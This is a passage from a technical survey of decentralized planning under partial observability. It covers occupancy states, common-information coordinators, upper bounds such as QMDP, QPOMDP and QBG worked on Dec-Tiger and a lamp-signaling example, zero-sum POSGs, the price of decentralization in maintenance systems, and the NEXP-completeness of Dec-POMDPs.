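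The planner does all of this before execution begins, and no agent has to compute the occupancy state. An agent that knew the whole plan could compute it, but this would not help it act, because the occupancy state describes everything that could have happened by a given stage and is the same in every run.

### From Witsenhausen to occupancy states

The idea predates the Dec-POMDP. In 1973 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen put decentralized control problems into a "standard form", in which a designer chooses the controllers' rules one step at a time and tracks the probability distribution that these rules produce. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Yüksel, 2018) builds in part on this form but defines the state, actions and transitions differently. It also covers continuous observations and actions, where it is not obvious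 that an optimal policy exists, and gives new conditions under which one does.

In planning research, Oliehoek and, independently, Dibangoye and colleagues arrived at the same kind of statistic and presented it at the same conference in 2013. Oliehoek wanted to replace the past joint policy in the optimal value function. Dibangoye and colleagues wanted to apply POMDP algorithms to teams, and published a longer journal version in 2016. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Bellman equation in that journal version.

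### When the agents share some observations

Control theorists had meanwhile developed a version for teams that share part of what they know. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) motivates it with a thought experiment. Suppose a single dynamic program finds the optimal policies for all agents, and the agents use it while acting. Every agent must then be able to compute the program's current state, so this state can depend only on what they all know. But if the program assigned an action to each such state, the agents would ignore everything they know privately, which is generally not optimal. Each step of the program must therefore choose functions that map each agent's private information to an action.

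The alternative is to solve a separate dynamic program for each agent, holding the other agents' policies fixed. Mahajan and Mannan point out that this finds only joint policies that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone, and these can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In the lamp problem, never lighting the lamp and always guessing 0 is such a joint policy.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) turns the thought experiment into a method by introducing a coordinator that sees only the common information, meaning the observations and actions that all agents know. At each stage, the coordinator sends every agent a prescription, which is a function from the agent's private information to an action. Unlike a decision rule, which covers everything an agent might know, a prescription covers only the private information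 the agent might have, given the common information that has actually arrived.

Their first example has one stage and two agents. Each agent sees a shared bit and a private bit, then picks one of two actions. An agent has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, so there are 256 pairs of rules to compare. For each value of the shared bit, an agent has only four prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The expected cost is a sum of two terms, one for each value of the shared bit, and the coordinator can minimize them separately, so it has to evaluate only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

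Over several stages, the coordinator keeps a distribution $\beta$ over the state and all the agents' private information, given the common information so far. If $\gamma$ stands for the prescriptions and $z$ for the information that the agents share next, the Bellman equation, written for rewards instead of costs, is

$$V_t(\beta) = \max_{\gamma} \Big[ R(\beta,\gamma) + \sum_z \Pr(z \mid \beta,\gamma)\, V_{t+1}\big(\beta^{\gamma,z}\big) \Big],$$

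where $\beta^{\gamma,z}$ is the updated distribution. This is the equation for a POMDP with prescriptions in place of actions. If the agents share everything, nothing private is left, each prescription is a single action, and $\beta$ is the joint belief. If they share nothing, $z$ is always empty, the sum disappears, and the equation is the one for occupancy states.

No real coordinator is necessary. Every agent knows the common information and the plan, so each can compute the same $\beta$ during execution. Unlike the occupancy state of a team that shares nothing, $\beta$ depends on what happens at run time.

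The lamp's setting is common information, because agent 1 chose it and agent 2 sees it. At stage 1 the coordinator can therefore treat a lit lamp and a dark one as separate problems, so the last-stage value is a sum over lamp settings with a maximum inside. At stage 0 there is no common information, since only agent 1 has seen the bit. The coordinator has to choose a prescription for both values of the bit at once, so this maximum stays outside the sum.

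Conditioning on common information makes each step easier than in the designer's version. Nayyar and colleagues note that the set of prescriptions is smaller than the set of complete rules whenever the agents share any information. They also show why working on one agent at a time could not have led to this result. If agent 2's policy used every detail of the common information, agent 1 would also need those details to predict agent 2. The agents can safely replace the details with $\beta$ only if they all do so together.

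### The optimal value is piecewise linear and convex

The equation over occupancy states has another property in common with the one for POMDPs. Fix a continuation $\rho$, meaning a joint decision rule for every stage from $t$ on. Its value from occupancy state $\sigma$ is an average of the values that the backward method computes for each pair of state and joint history:

$$V_t^\rho(\sigma) = \sum_{s,\theta} \sigma(s,\theta)\, V_t^\rho(s,\theta).$$

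The numbers $V_t^\rho(s,\theta)$ don't depend on $\sigma$, so this is a linear function of $\sigma$. Some deterministic continuation is always optimal, and there are finitely many of them. Hence

$$V_t^*(\sigma) = \max_{\rho} V_t^\rho(\sigma)$$

is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is always piecewise linear and convex. Dibangoye and colleagues first proved this for Dec-POMDPs, by induction over the stages, and Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, give a simpler proof.

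In the lamp problem, agent 2 has four rules for the last stage, and each gives a linear function. If agent 2 guesses 1 only when the lamp is lit, the function is $\sigma(0,\text{dark}) + \sigma(1,\text{lit})$. Its values for agent 1's four rules, in the order of the table, are 0.6, 1, 0 and 0.4. Subtracting the penalties gives 0.6, 0.96, −0.06 and 0.30, the same values as the first definition of $Q^*$. That definition uses only the linear function for the optimal joint policy, whereas the optimal value is the maximum over all four functions.

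Convexity means that the value of a mixture of two occupancy states is never more than the average of their values. Suppose agent 1 flips a fair coin to decide whether to light the lamp only for a 1 or only for a 0. Each rule alone gives a last-stage value of 1. If agent 2 doesn't see the coin, it learns nothing from the lamp. The four probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 for a dark lamp and 0.3 and 0.2 for a lit one, so the value is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Knowing how the coin landed would let agent 2 raise the value by 0.4.

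A planner can reuse work done at one occupancy state at others. When it evaluates a continuation, it obtains a linear function that is a lower bound on the optimal value at every occupancy state of that stage, including those it has never visited. A table of values for past joint policies does not allow this reuse, because there is no useful sense in which one past joint policy lies between two others.

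### Merging histories without loss

Occupancy states still assign a probability to every joint history, and many histories carry the same information. Two histories $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ of agent $i$ are probabilistically equivalent if they give the same distribution over the state and the other agents' histories:

$$\Pr(s,\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i,\varphi_t) = \Pr(s,\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i',\varphi_t) \quad \text{for all } s, \theta_{-i}.$$

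The planner can then treat $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ as one history. With the other agents' policies fixed, anything agent $i$ might do from now on has the same expected reward after either history, because the reward depends only on the state, the others' histories and what everyone does next. A plan that is optimal after one is therefore optimal after the other, so the agent can use the same plan for both without losing value. Dibangoye and colleagues credit this result to Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan. Oliehoek and colleagues cluster histories incrementally during optimal planning.

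After two rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, the histories "left, right" and "right, left" are equivalent. After either one, the tiger is equally likely to be behind each door, and the partner's hearing errors are independent of the agent's own. Merging them leaves three histories per agent instead of four and reduces the number of joint decision rules from 6,561 to 729. After $k$ rounds of listening, only the number of times an agent heard "left" matters, so each agent has $k+1$ distinct histories instead of $2^k$.

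Which histories are equivalent depends on the past joint policy. If the agents opened a door at stage 0 and listened at stage 1, the first sound is uninformative, so "left, right" is equivalent to "right, right" and no longer to "right, left".

Clustering histories is different from merging past joint policies that produce the same occupancy state. Oliehoek found that how much clustering a problem allows does not predict how many of its past joint policies can be merged. In the broadcast-channel and recycling-robot problems, many histories can be clustered, but the past joint policies produce mostly different distributions.

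Dibangoye and colleagues go further by trying to keep only each agent's most recent actions and observations. Their procedure starts with a window of length zero and lengthens it until the shortened histories give the same distribution as the full ones. In Dec-Tiger, which they solved for up to ten stages, the window never exceeded three steps. It never exceeded one step in the recycling-robot problem, even over 100 stages. They had shown earlier that when agents cannot affect or observe one another, a distribution over states is enough and no history is needed.

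A planner may also accept a window that is slightly too short. Dibangoye and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

$$h \times D \times (\text{highest reward} - \text{lowest reward}),$$

where $D$ is the total probability, added up over the stages, that one would have to move to turn the approximate occupancy states into the exact ones. The bound is loose. In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 3 the rewards span 121 points, so moving just 1% of the probability already allows for a loss of 3.63, most of the optimal value of 5.19.

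### Has the difficulty only moved?

One can object that the Bellman equation over occupancy states just rearranges the search over joint policies into stages. At stage 5 of Dec-Tiger, without merging, an occupancy state has 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 entries, which a computer handles easily. But each agent has 32 observation histories and three actions for each, so it has $3^{32}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, decision rules. The maximum in the Bellman equation therefore ranges over about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ joint decision rules.

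Peralez and colleagues regard this maximization as the main obstacle. The computation it requires grows doubly exponentially, so even one application of the Bellman equation is impractical in realistic problems with long horizons. They instead choose the agents' rules one after another during planning. Oliehoek likewise acknowledges that extending a past joint policy at later stages, the bottleneck in the best search methods of the time, remains a bottleneck with occupancy states. Storing the distributions also takes a lot of memory. In three of the six benchmarks, counting them at stage 3 exceeded the two-gigabyte memory limit.

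The objection holds in the worst case. In the fire-fighting problem, every past joint policy has its own occupancy state, so a planner gains nothing by recognizing duplicates. But convexity, the merging of histories and the bound on approximation errors all require a state for which distances and averages are meaningful, and they help even when no two past joint policies lead to the same occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues tested them separately. Their algorithm solved Dec-Tiger for up to six stages within the 1,000-second time limit when it used full histories but a more efficient maximization. It solved ten stages in 66 seconds with merged histories.

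### Two players with opposed interests

Researchers have carried the recursion over to zero-sum games, in which two players with private observations share a hidden state and one player's gain is the other's loss. An occupancy state still determines the expected reward and the next occupancy state, given both players' decision rules. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* writes the recursion with an equilibrium in place of the maximum:

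$$V_t(\sigma) = \operatorname*{NE}_{\delta_1,\delta_2} \Big[ R(\sigma,\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle) + V_{t+1}\big(T(\sigma,\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle)\big) \Big],$$

where NE stands for the value at a Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game in brackets.

This gives the right value, but the rules it produces may be unsafe to play. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails at stage 0, and player 2 picks at stage 1 without seeing the choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the two match and loses 1 otherwise. If player 1 picks heads with probability one half, every choice by player 2 has an expected payoff of 0, so "always heads" is an equilibrium of the last stage. But if player 2 always picked heads, player 1 could switch to heads and win every time.

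In a team, a planner can break such a tie however it likes, because no one will exploit the choice. The difference also shows in the shape of the value function. If $p$ is the probability that player 1 picks heads, an opponent holds the value at the last stage down to

$$\min(2p-1,\ 1-2p) = -|2p-1|,$$

which is concave and highest at $p = \tfrac12$. A partner who wanted the pennies to match would instead raise it to $|2p-1|$, which is convex and highest at $p=0$ and $p=1$. This is why a team never needs to randomize and an adversary often must. In general, as Delage and colleagues explain, the value is concave in the probabilities of player 1's histories and convex in those of player 2's, provided that the conditional probabilities of the other player's histories stay fixed. Cunha and colleagues show that the value is convex in the whole occupancy state if one describes that state in suitable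 coordinates.

The players also no longer have a common planner. Each player knows its own past decision rules but not its opponent's, so neither can compute the occupancy state. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each player its own state, the occupancy set. This set contains every occupancy state consistent with the player's own past rules, whatever the opponent has done. The player can update the set using only its own next rule, and it judges its complete policy by the worst outcome in the final set.

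In matching pennies, this removes the unsafe choice. At stage 1, player 2's occupancy set contains the distributions for all values of $p$. If player 2 picks heads with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and the worst case for player 2 over the set is $|2q-1|$. This is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, so player 2 must randomize evenly and "always heads" is no longer a solution. Escudie and colleagues prove that their reduction preserves the values and equilibria of the original game, and argue that earlier reductions did not. In their experiments, a standard POMDP method adapted to the reduced game matched or outperformed existing solvers.

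However, sets of distributions are hard to work with, and the number of probabilities in each distribution still grows exponentially with the horizon. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* identifies the size of this space, rather than the recursion, as the remaining difficulty. Its algorithm represents the guaranteed value of each player's current policy by a single linear function and improves the policies only along the occupancy states they lead to, which avoids approximating the optimal value over the whole space. The algorithm is competitive with earlier methods at short horizons, and at longer ones it often achieves a better trade-off between running time and how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the result. Its convergence guarantee requires exact updates and sufficient exploration.

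## Upper bounds from giving agents more information

Planning over occupancy states still requires maximizing over an enormous number of joint decision rules. A planner can get approximate values with much less computation by solving an easier problem, in which the agents know more than they actually will. A team can always ignore extra information, so the optimal value of the easier problem is an upper bound on that of the real one. Oliehoek and colleagues compare three such bounds. Each assigns a number to every pair of joint history and joint action, so it can replace $Q^*$ as the payoff function of the Bayesian games.

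### Three assumptions about what the agents will know

$Q_{\text{MDP}}$ assumes that every agent will see the state from the next stage on. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed it in 1995 for single agents. The planner solves the MDP that ignores observations, then averages the result over the joint belief:

$$Q_{\text{M}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{M}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{MDP}}(\theta,a) = \sum_s b(s \mid \theta)\, Q_{\text{M}}(s,a).$$

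The maximum is inside the sum over next states, so the next joint action can depend on that state. The current joint action cannot depend on the current state, because $a$ is fixed in the average over $s$.

$Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ assumes that the agents will pool all their observations immediately. Writing $\theta' = (\theta,a,o)$ for the next joint history,

$$Q_{\text{POMDP}}(\theta,a) = R(\theta,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid \theta,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{POMDP}}(\theta',a').$$

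Here the maximum is inside the sum over joint observations. The next joint action may depend on everything all the agents have observed, but not on the state. This is the centralized value, which a single controller could achieve.

$Q_{\text{BG}}$, which Oliehoek and Vlassis introduced in 2007, assumes that the agents will pool their observations one stage late. When they next act, they all know $\theta$ and $a$, but each knows only its own part of the newest observation:

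$$Q_{\text{BG}}(\theta,a) = R(\theta,a) + \max_{\beta} \sum_o \Pr(o \mid \theta,a)\, Q_{\text{BG}}\big(\theta',\beta(o)\big), \qquad \beta(o) = \langle \beta_1(o_1),\dots,\beta_n(o_n)\rangle.$$

The maximum is now outside the sum over the newest joint observation. The planner chooses a rule $\beta_i$ for each agent that maps the agent's own latest observation to an action, and these rules can depend on $\theta$ and $a$. In the real problem, the maximum is outside the sum over all joint histories of the stage.

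The assumptions also determine how much computation each bound needs. $Q_{\text{M}}$ requires one value per state, joint action and stage. The other two bounds require values for every joint history or joint belief that can occur, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the horizon. Both are piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief, so a planner can also approximate them with standard POMDP methods. $Q_{\text{BG}}$ adds a small Bayesian game for each joint history and joint action, but the size of each game does not grow with the horizon. In Dec-Tiger, each of these games has 81 joint decision rules, while the real game has 6,561 after two rounds of listening.

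### Why the bounds are ordered

Oliehoek and colleagues relate the bounds through delayed communication. With a delay of $k$ stages, each agent at stage $t$ knows the joint history up to stage $t-k$, plus its own actions and observations since then. A delay of 0 gives $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, and a delay of 1 gives $Q_{\text{BG}}$. With a delay of $h$, no message arrives before the problem ends, so the model is the original Dec-POMDP. If the initial observations are empty, a delay of $h-1$ is enough.

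A team with delay $k$ can carry out any joint policy designed for delay $k+1$ by waiting one more stage before using each message, so its optimal value is at least as high as with delay $k+1$. Oliehoek and colleagues prove this for action values as well, by induction from the last stage backward. They turn the delayed problem into an MDP whose state combines a joint history with the joint plan the agents have already committed to for the next $k$ stages. The introduction to their appendix reverses the direction of the result, but the theorem states it correctly.

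For the three bounds, each step of the induction comes down to moving a maximum past a sum. At the last stage, all three bounds and $Q^*$ equal the expected immediate reward. Suppose the ordering holds at the next stage. Once $\theta$ and $a$ are fixed, an agent's next action under any decision rule can vary only with its newest observation. The optimal joint decision rule therefore acts as one particular $\beta$, and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ uses the best $\beta$, so it is at least as large as $Q^*$. $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ moves the maximum inside the sum over joint observations, which, as before, can only raise the value. Choosing a joint action separately for each state can raise it again:

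$$\max_{a'} \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid \theta')\, Q_{\text{M}}(s',a') \;\leq\; \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid \theta')\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{M}}(s',a').$$

Together these steps give

$$Q^* \leq Q_{\text{BG}} \leq Q_{\text{POMDP}} \leq Q_{\text{MDP}}.$$

### The bounds for Dec-Tiger

With a horizon of 3, the four value functions give these values at the start of Dec-Tiger:

| Value function | What each agent knows at stage 2 | Best plan | Value |
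|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | Its own two sounds | Listen twice, then open a door if its own sounds agree | 5.1908 |
| $Q_{\text{BG}}$ | Both first sounds and its own second sound | Listen twice, then open a door together if the first sounds agree | 8.815 |
| $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ | All four sounds | Listen twice, then open a door together if at least three sounds agree | 13.0155 |
| $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ | The tiger's position, which it also knew at stage 1 | Listen once, then open the treasure door together twice | 38 |

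$Q_{\text{MDP}}$ assumes that the agents can see where the tiger is from stage 1 onward, but not at stage 0. Their best joint action at stage 0 is therefore to listen, which gives a reward of −2. They then collect +20 at each of the two remaining stages, for a total of 38. The MDP value of 60 found earlier assumed that they could also see the tiger at stage 0.

For $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, at least three of the four sounds are correct with probability 0.8905, and at least three are wrong with probability 0.0120. With the remaining probability, 0.0975, the sounds split evenly and the controller listens. The value is

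$$-4 + 0.8905 \times 20 - 0.0975 \times 2 - 0.0120 \times 50 = 13.0155,$$

using unrounded probabilities. If the first two sounds agree, the controller could also open a door at stage 1 and listen at stage 2. That is worth 15.89 from stage 1 on, slightly less than the 16.45 it gets by listening again.

For $Q_{\text{BG}}$, the agents learn each other's first sounds just before they act at stage 2. Weighting the rewards by the probabilities that these sounds are both correct, both wrong or different gives

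$$-4 + 0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 2 = 8.815.$$

This plan does not depend on the agents' second sounds. Suppose both first sounds were "left". If each agent opened the right-hand door only after hearing "left" again, and otherwise listened, the expected reward at stage 2 would be 15.34. If both agents opened that door regardless of the new sounds, it would be 17.89, because certainty about what the partner will do is worth more here than a sound that only one agent has heard.

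A delay of two stages gives exactly 5.1908, because the only shared history that could arrive by stage 2 is the empty one. The largest gap in the table, between 13.0155 and 38, accounts for about three quarters of the amount by which $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ exceeds the optimum. The agents could not close this gap by communicating, because it comes from seeing where the tiger is.

The size of the error also varies within a problem. Oliehoek and colleagues plotted the bounds for every joint history that an optimal policy can reach in a problem where two robots try to meet on a two-by-two grid. The bounds were close to the optimal value for some histories and far above it for others.

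### Why none of the bounds rewards signaling

In the lamp problem, all three bounds give 1.0, although the team can earn at most 0.96. As shown earlier, the MDP equation gives 1.0 because the state includes the bit. Under $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, agent 2 knows the bit because agent 1 observed it, and this is also true under $Q_{\text{BG}}$ because agent 1 observed it one stage earlier, at stage 0. In each case agent 2 guesses correctly whatever the lamp shows, so lighting the lamp loses 0.1 and brings no benefit.

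| Agent 1 lights the lamp | Value according to all three bounds | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Only for a 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Only for a 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Always | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The bounds are exact for the two rules that inform agent 2 and 0.4 too high for the two that do not. An upper bound never puts an action's value too low, but it can overestimate the alternatives by more, and researchers then describe it as undervaluing that kind of action.

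Each bound is blind to whatever its assumption supplies for free. $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ undervalues gathering information about the state, because it assumes that the state will be visible at the next stage anyway. Dec-Tiger is an extreme case. Agents that can see the tiger earn 20 at every later stage whatever they do now, so

$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(\theta_t,a) = R(\theta_t,a) + 20\,(h-1-t).$$

The second term is the same for every joint action. Choosing by $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ therefore means choosing the highest immediate reward.

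$Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ includes the value of listening, since the controller has to find out where the tiger is, but it undervalues actions that inform teammates. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that an action may help one agent learn what another has observed, which is redundant under centralized control.

$Q_{\text{BG}}$ has the same defect, even though it keeps the newest observations private. An agent's action can reveal only what that agent knew when it acted, and with a one-stage delay its teammates receive all of that information before they next act. Signaling can therefore be useful only when the delay is at least two stages. In the lamp problem, a two-stage delay gives the correct value of 0.96.

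### Acting on a bound

A planner can use a bound in place of $Q^*$ in forward-sweep policy computation, which solves one Bayesian game per stage, from first to last. The agents can carry out the resulting joint policy, but it may not be optimal. In the lamp problem, all three bounds lead agent 1 to leave the lamp off, and the team earns 0.6.

In experiments first published in 2008, Oliehoek and colleagues found that all three bounds produced the optimal policy for Dec-Tiger at horizon 3. At horizon 4, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ again led to the optimum of 4.80, but $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ led to a policy worth only 3.19, which follows the three-stage optimum and then wastes the last stage on listening. Under the optimal four-stage policy, the agents listen three times, and each opens a door at the last stage only if it has heard the same sound all three times.

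The mistake follows from the formula for $Q_{\text{MDP}}$, which assigns no value to hearing the third sound. At stages 0 and 1, listening has the highest immediate reward, so a planner that ignores the future still chooses correctly. At stage 2, opening a door after two matching sounds has an expected immediate reward of 9.19, while listening has a reward of $-2$, so the planner opens the door.

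A tighter bound does not always produce a better policy, however. Oliehoek and colleagues tested a skewed version of Dec-Tiger in which the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. If both agents open the right-hand door immediately, their expected reward for that stage is 6. The problem then resets, and at horizon 3 the two remaining stages are worth only −4, for a total of 2, whereas the optimum is 5.84. Both $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ and $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ still rank opening the door first, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ by 16.82 to 13.80. Only $Q_{\text{BG}}$ leads to the optimal policy.

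At horizon 4, opening the door at once is optimal. The three remaining stages are worth 5.19, for a total of 11.19. $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ ranks this choice highest, as before, and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ also leads to the optimal policy. But $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ assigns 23.67 to listening first and 19.02 to opening the door, because a controller that heard both sounds could open a door with more confidence at stage 1 and still have two stages left. The agents cannot pool their sounds, so the sweep based on $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ misses the optimum, while the one based on the looser $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ finds it. The sweep depends on whether a bound ranks the joint decision rules correctly, so a large error that is the same for every rule does no harm.

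Keeping more than one candidate makes the sweep more reliable. When Oliehoek and colleagues kept the two best-ranked joint decision rules at each step instead of one, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ led to an optimal policy in all their experiments. The lamp problem shows that this is not guaranteed, although the second-ranked rule there is optimal. An exact search avoids the difficulty by using the bounds only to rule out policies.

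### Losses in engineering systems

The gap between the centralized value and what a decentralized team achieves also indicates how much the team might gain from better communication. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* measures this gap for inspection and maintenance. Each system has four components, each with its own agent, and works as long as at least $k$ of them work, so all four are needed when $k=4$ and any one is enough when $k=1$.

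A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and gets worse at random unless its agent repairs it. At each step, an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. Inspections are imperfect, and without one the agent learns nothing about the component's condition. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, and inspections between 3 and 8. The team also pays a fixed cost of 4 for starting an intervention, so agents can save by acting at the same time. Finally, the team pays a large penalty proportional to the probability that the whole system has failed.

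The systems are small enough for SARSOP, an approximate POMDP solver that also reports how far it may be from the optimum, to find a near-optimal centralized policy. If $C^*$ is the expected cost of that policy and $C_{\text{dec}}$ the cost of a decentralized one, the price of decentralization is

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%.$$

The researchers trained a range of reinforcement learning methods ten times each and compared the best policies with the centralized one. The mean gap across decentralized methods was 0.3% when all four components had to work, and it rose steadily as fewer were needed, reaching 10.3% when one was enough. In that case, the best method had a gap of 6.3%. The trend also held in systems with two or three components, without the fixed cost of intervening, and with half the failure penalty.

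Redundancy makes the agents' decisions depend on one another. Each agent can just maintain its own components if all of them are essential, but if one is enough, maintaining all four is wasteful and the agents have to agree on which ones to let fail. The near-optimal centralized policy and the best decentralized policy both maintain the two components that are cheapest to repair. In the decentralized policy, the two agents repair at staggered intervals of five steps and never inspect.

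These percentages do not measure the value of information alone, because a learning algorithm may fail to find the best policy that its agents could carry out. Let $C^*_{\text{dec}}$ be the lowest cost that any decentralized joint policy can achieve. Then

$$C_{\text{dec}} - C^* = \underbrace{(C_{\text{dec}} - C^*_{\text{dec}})}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{(C^*_{\text{dec}} - C^*)}_{\text{information}}.$$

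The study acknowledges both sources of loss but does not compute $C^*_{\text{dec}}$, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. In the hardest system, some decentralized policy comes within 6.3% of the centralized cost, so restricted information accounts for at most 6.3 of the 10.3 percentage points in the mean gap, and learning accounts for at least 4.

Other results from the study also point to learning as a source of lost reward. One method gave every agent all the available information but had them choose actions separately. Its best run in the hardest system maintained only one component, and some runs of a single controller that chose entire joint actions ended up with the same inferior policy. The researchers also tested the methods on a repeated game in which two agents earn 11 per round if both choose the right action but receive a large penalty if only one does. Several methods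 settled for a safer combination worth 7, earning 175 over 25 rounds instead of 275. Restricted information cannot explain any of that loss because the game has nothing to observe.

### When communication depends on the state

Al-Husseini and colleagues compute optimal values instead of learning policies, so the differences they report are due to information alone. Their semi-decentralized model lies between one where agents never communicate and one where they share everything. Whether an agent can communicate depends on chance, the state and the agents' actions. Agents that can communicate pool their histories and follow a common policy, while the others act on what they individually know.

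With a fixed delay, the agents' actions don't affect when a message arrives, whereas in the semi-decentralized model an agent may go somewhere or take an action partly so that it can talk to its partner. The table compares optimal values for several benchmarks, with horizons in brackets.

| Benchmark | When the agents can share histories | Never share | Share when possible | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
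| Dec-Tiger (8) | With probability 0.75 when both listen | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| Fire fighting (5) | When both fight fire at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (4) | When both are in a designated area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers (6) | Near an unfinished site that needs one rover | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers (6) | Near an unfinished site that needs both rovers | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
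| Medical evacuation (7) | When one vehicle has reached a pickup or delivery site and the other is one cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

The written description of Dec-Tiger gives a hearing accuracy of 0.75, but the values match those for the usual 0.85. In that problem, occasional sharing closes about 42% of the gap in value between never sharing and always sharing. In the fire-fighting problem, even constant communication would add little. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must pick up a patient together and deliver them to a hospital. The benefit of sharing there depends heavily on the horizon. At horizon 6, the values for never, occasional and constant sharing differ by less than 0.02, but at horizon 7 occasional sharing nearly doubles the value and closes 92% of the gap.

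The two versions of the Mars problem differ only in where the rovers can communicate. At horizon 6, communicating near the sites that one rover can handle alone does not help, while communicating near the sites where both must drill at once helps almost as much as sharing everything.

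## Finding an optimal joint policy and what it costs

At least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic, so a planner could find one by evaluating every deterministic joint policy and keeping the best. In Dec-Tiger with horizon $h$, each agent's deterministic policy picks one of three actions after each of $2^h-1$ observation histories, so the two agents have $3^{2(2^h-1)}$ deterministic joint policies.

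| Horizon | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

Each extra stage squares the number of joint policies and multiplies the result by nine. If a computer could barely solve a horizon-4 problem this way, one a million times as fast still could not solve a horizon-5 problem.

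### Why no fast algorithm exists

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the difficulty extends beyond brute-force search. They studied the question of whether, for a given Dec-POMDP, horizon and number $K$, some joint policy has a value of at least $K$. With two or more agents, this question is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), which means that it belongs to NEXP and is as hard as any problem in that class. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time, although finding the proof may take much longer.

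Deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with at least a given value is in NEXP, because such a policy can serve as the proof, and it can be written out and evaluated in exponential time. This assumes that the horizon is smaller than the number of states, since a few digits could otherwise specify an enormous horizon.

Bernstein and colleagues show that the question is as hard as anything in NEXP by translating a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether one can fill an $n \times n$ grid with given types of tile so that all neighbors are compatible and a prescribed type is in the top-left corner. It is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify a huge grid.

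In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random, one bit of their coordinates at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits for the first square, and agent 2 sees only those for the second. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team receives 0 if the answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 otherwise. For example, agents with the same square must name the same tile. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares requires only 40 random bits. The state contains only the latest bit, a counter and how the squares are related, not their positions.

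An agent's policy assigns a tile to every square it might see, so it is a tiling of the whole grid, which here has more than a million squares. Any pair of squares can come up, so the expected reward is 0 only if both agents use the same correct tiling. Each agent makes only one real decision and cannot influence what the other sees. The problem is hard because each agent must choose a tile without knowing its partner's square. A controller that saw both squares could choose compatible tiles for each pair separately, without finding a tiling of the whole grid.

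P and NEXP are provably different classes, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues say the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. They left open in their conference paper whether two-agent Dec-MDPs are equally hard, then showed in the 2002 journal version that they are.

With one agent, the question is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and therefore in at most exponential time. The planner can explore the agent's histories one branch at a time and reuse the memory, because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would do after another, but in a team it does. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) cites the result that planning for a single agent is PSPACE-hard even with deterministic observations, whereas an MDP with $K$ states,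 $K$ actions and $K$ stages takes on the order of $K^4$ steps.

Finding an approximate solution is also intractable, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that Peralez and colleagues cite. The tiling construction does not rule out a tractable approximation, because one incompatible pair on the large grid lowers the expected reward by only about $10^{-12}$.

With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it correctly for every Dec-POMDP. If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per stage, a planner can still get within any chosen error of the optimal value by planning for a large enough finite number of stages. When rewards are no larger than $c$ in size, those after the first $\ell$ stages contribute at most $c\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$. For Dec-Tiger with $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is less than 1 after 66 stages.

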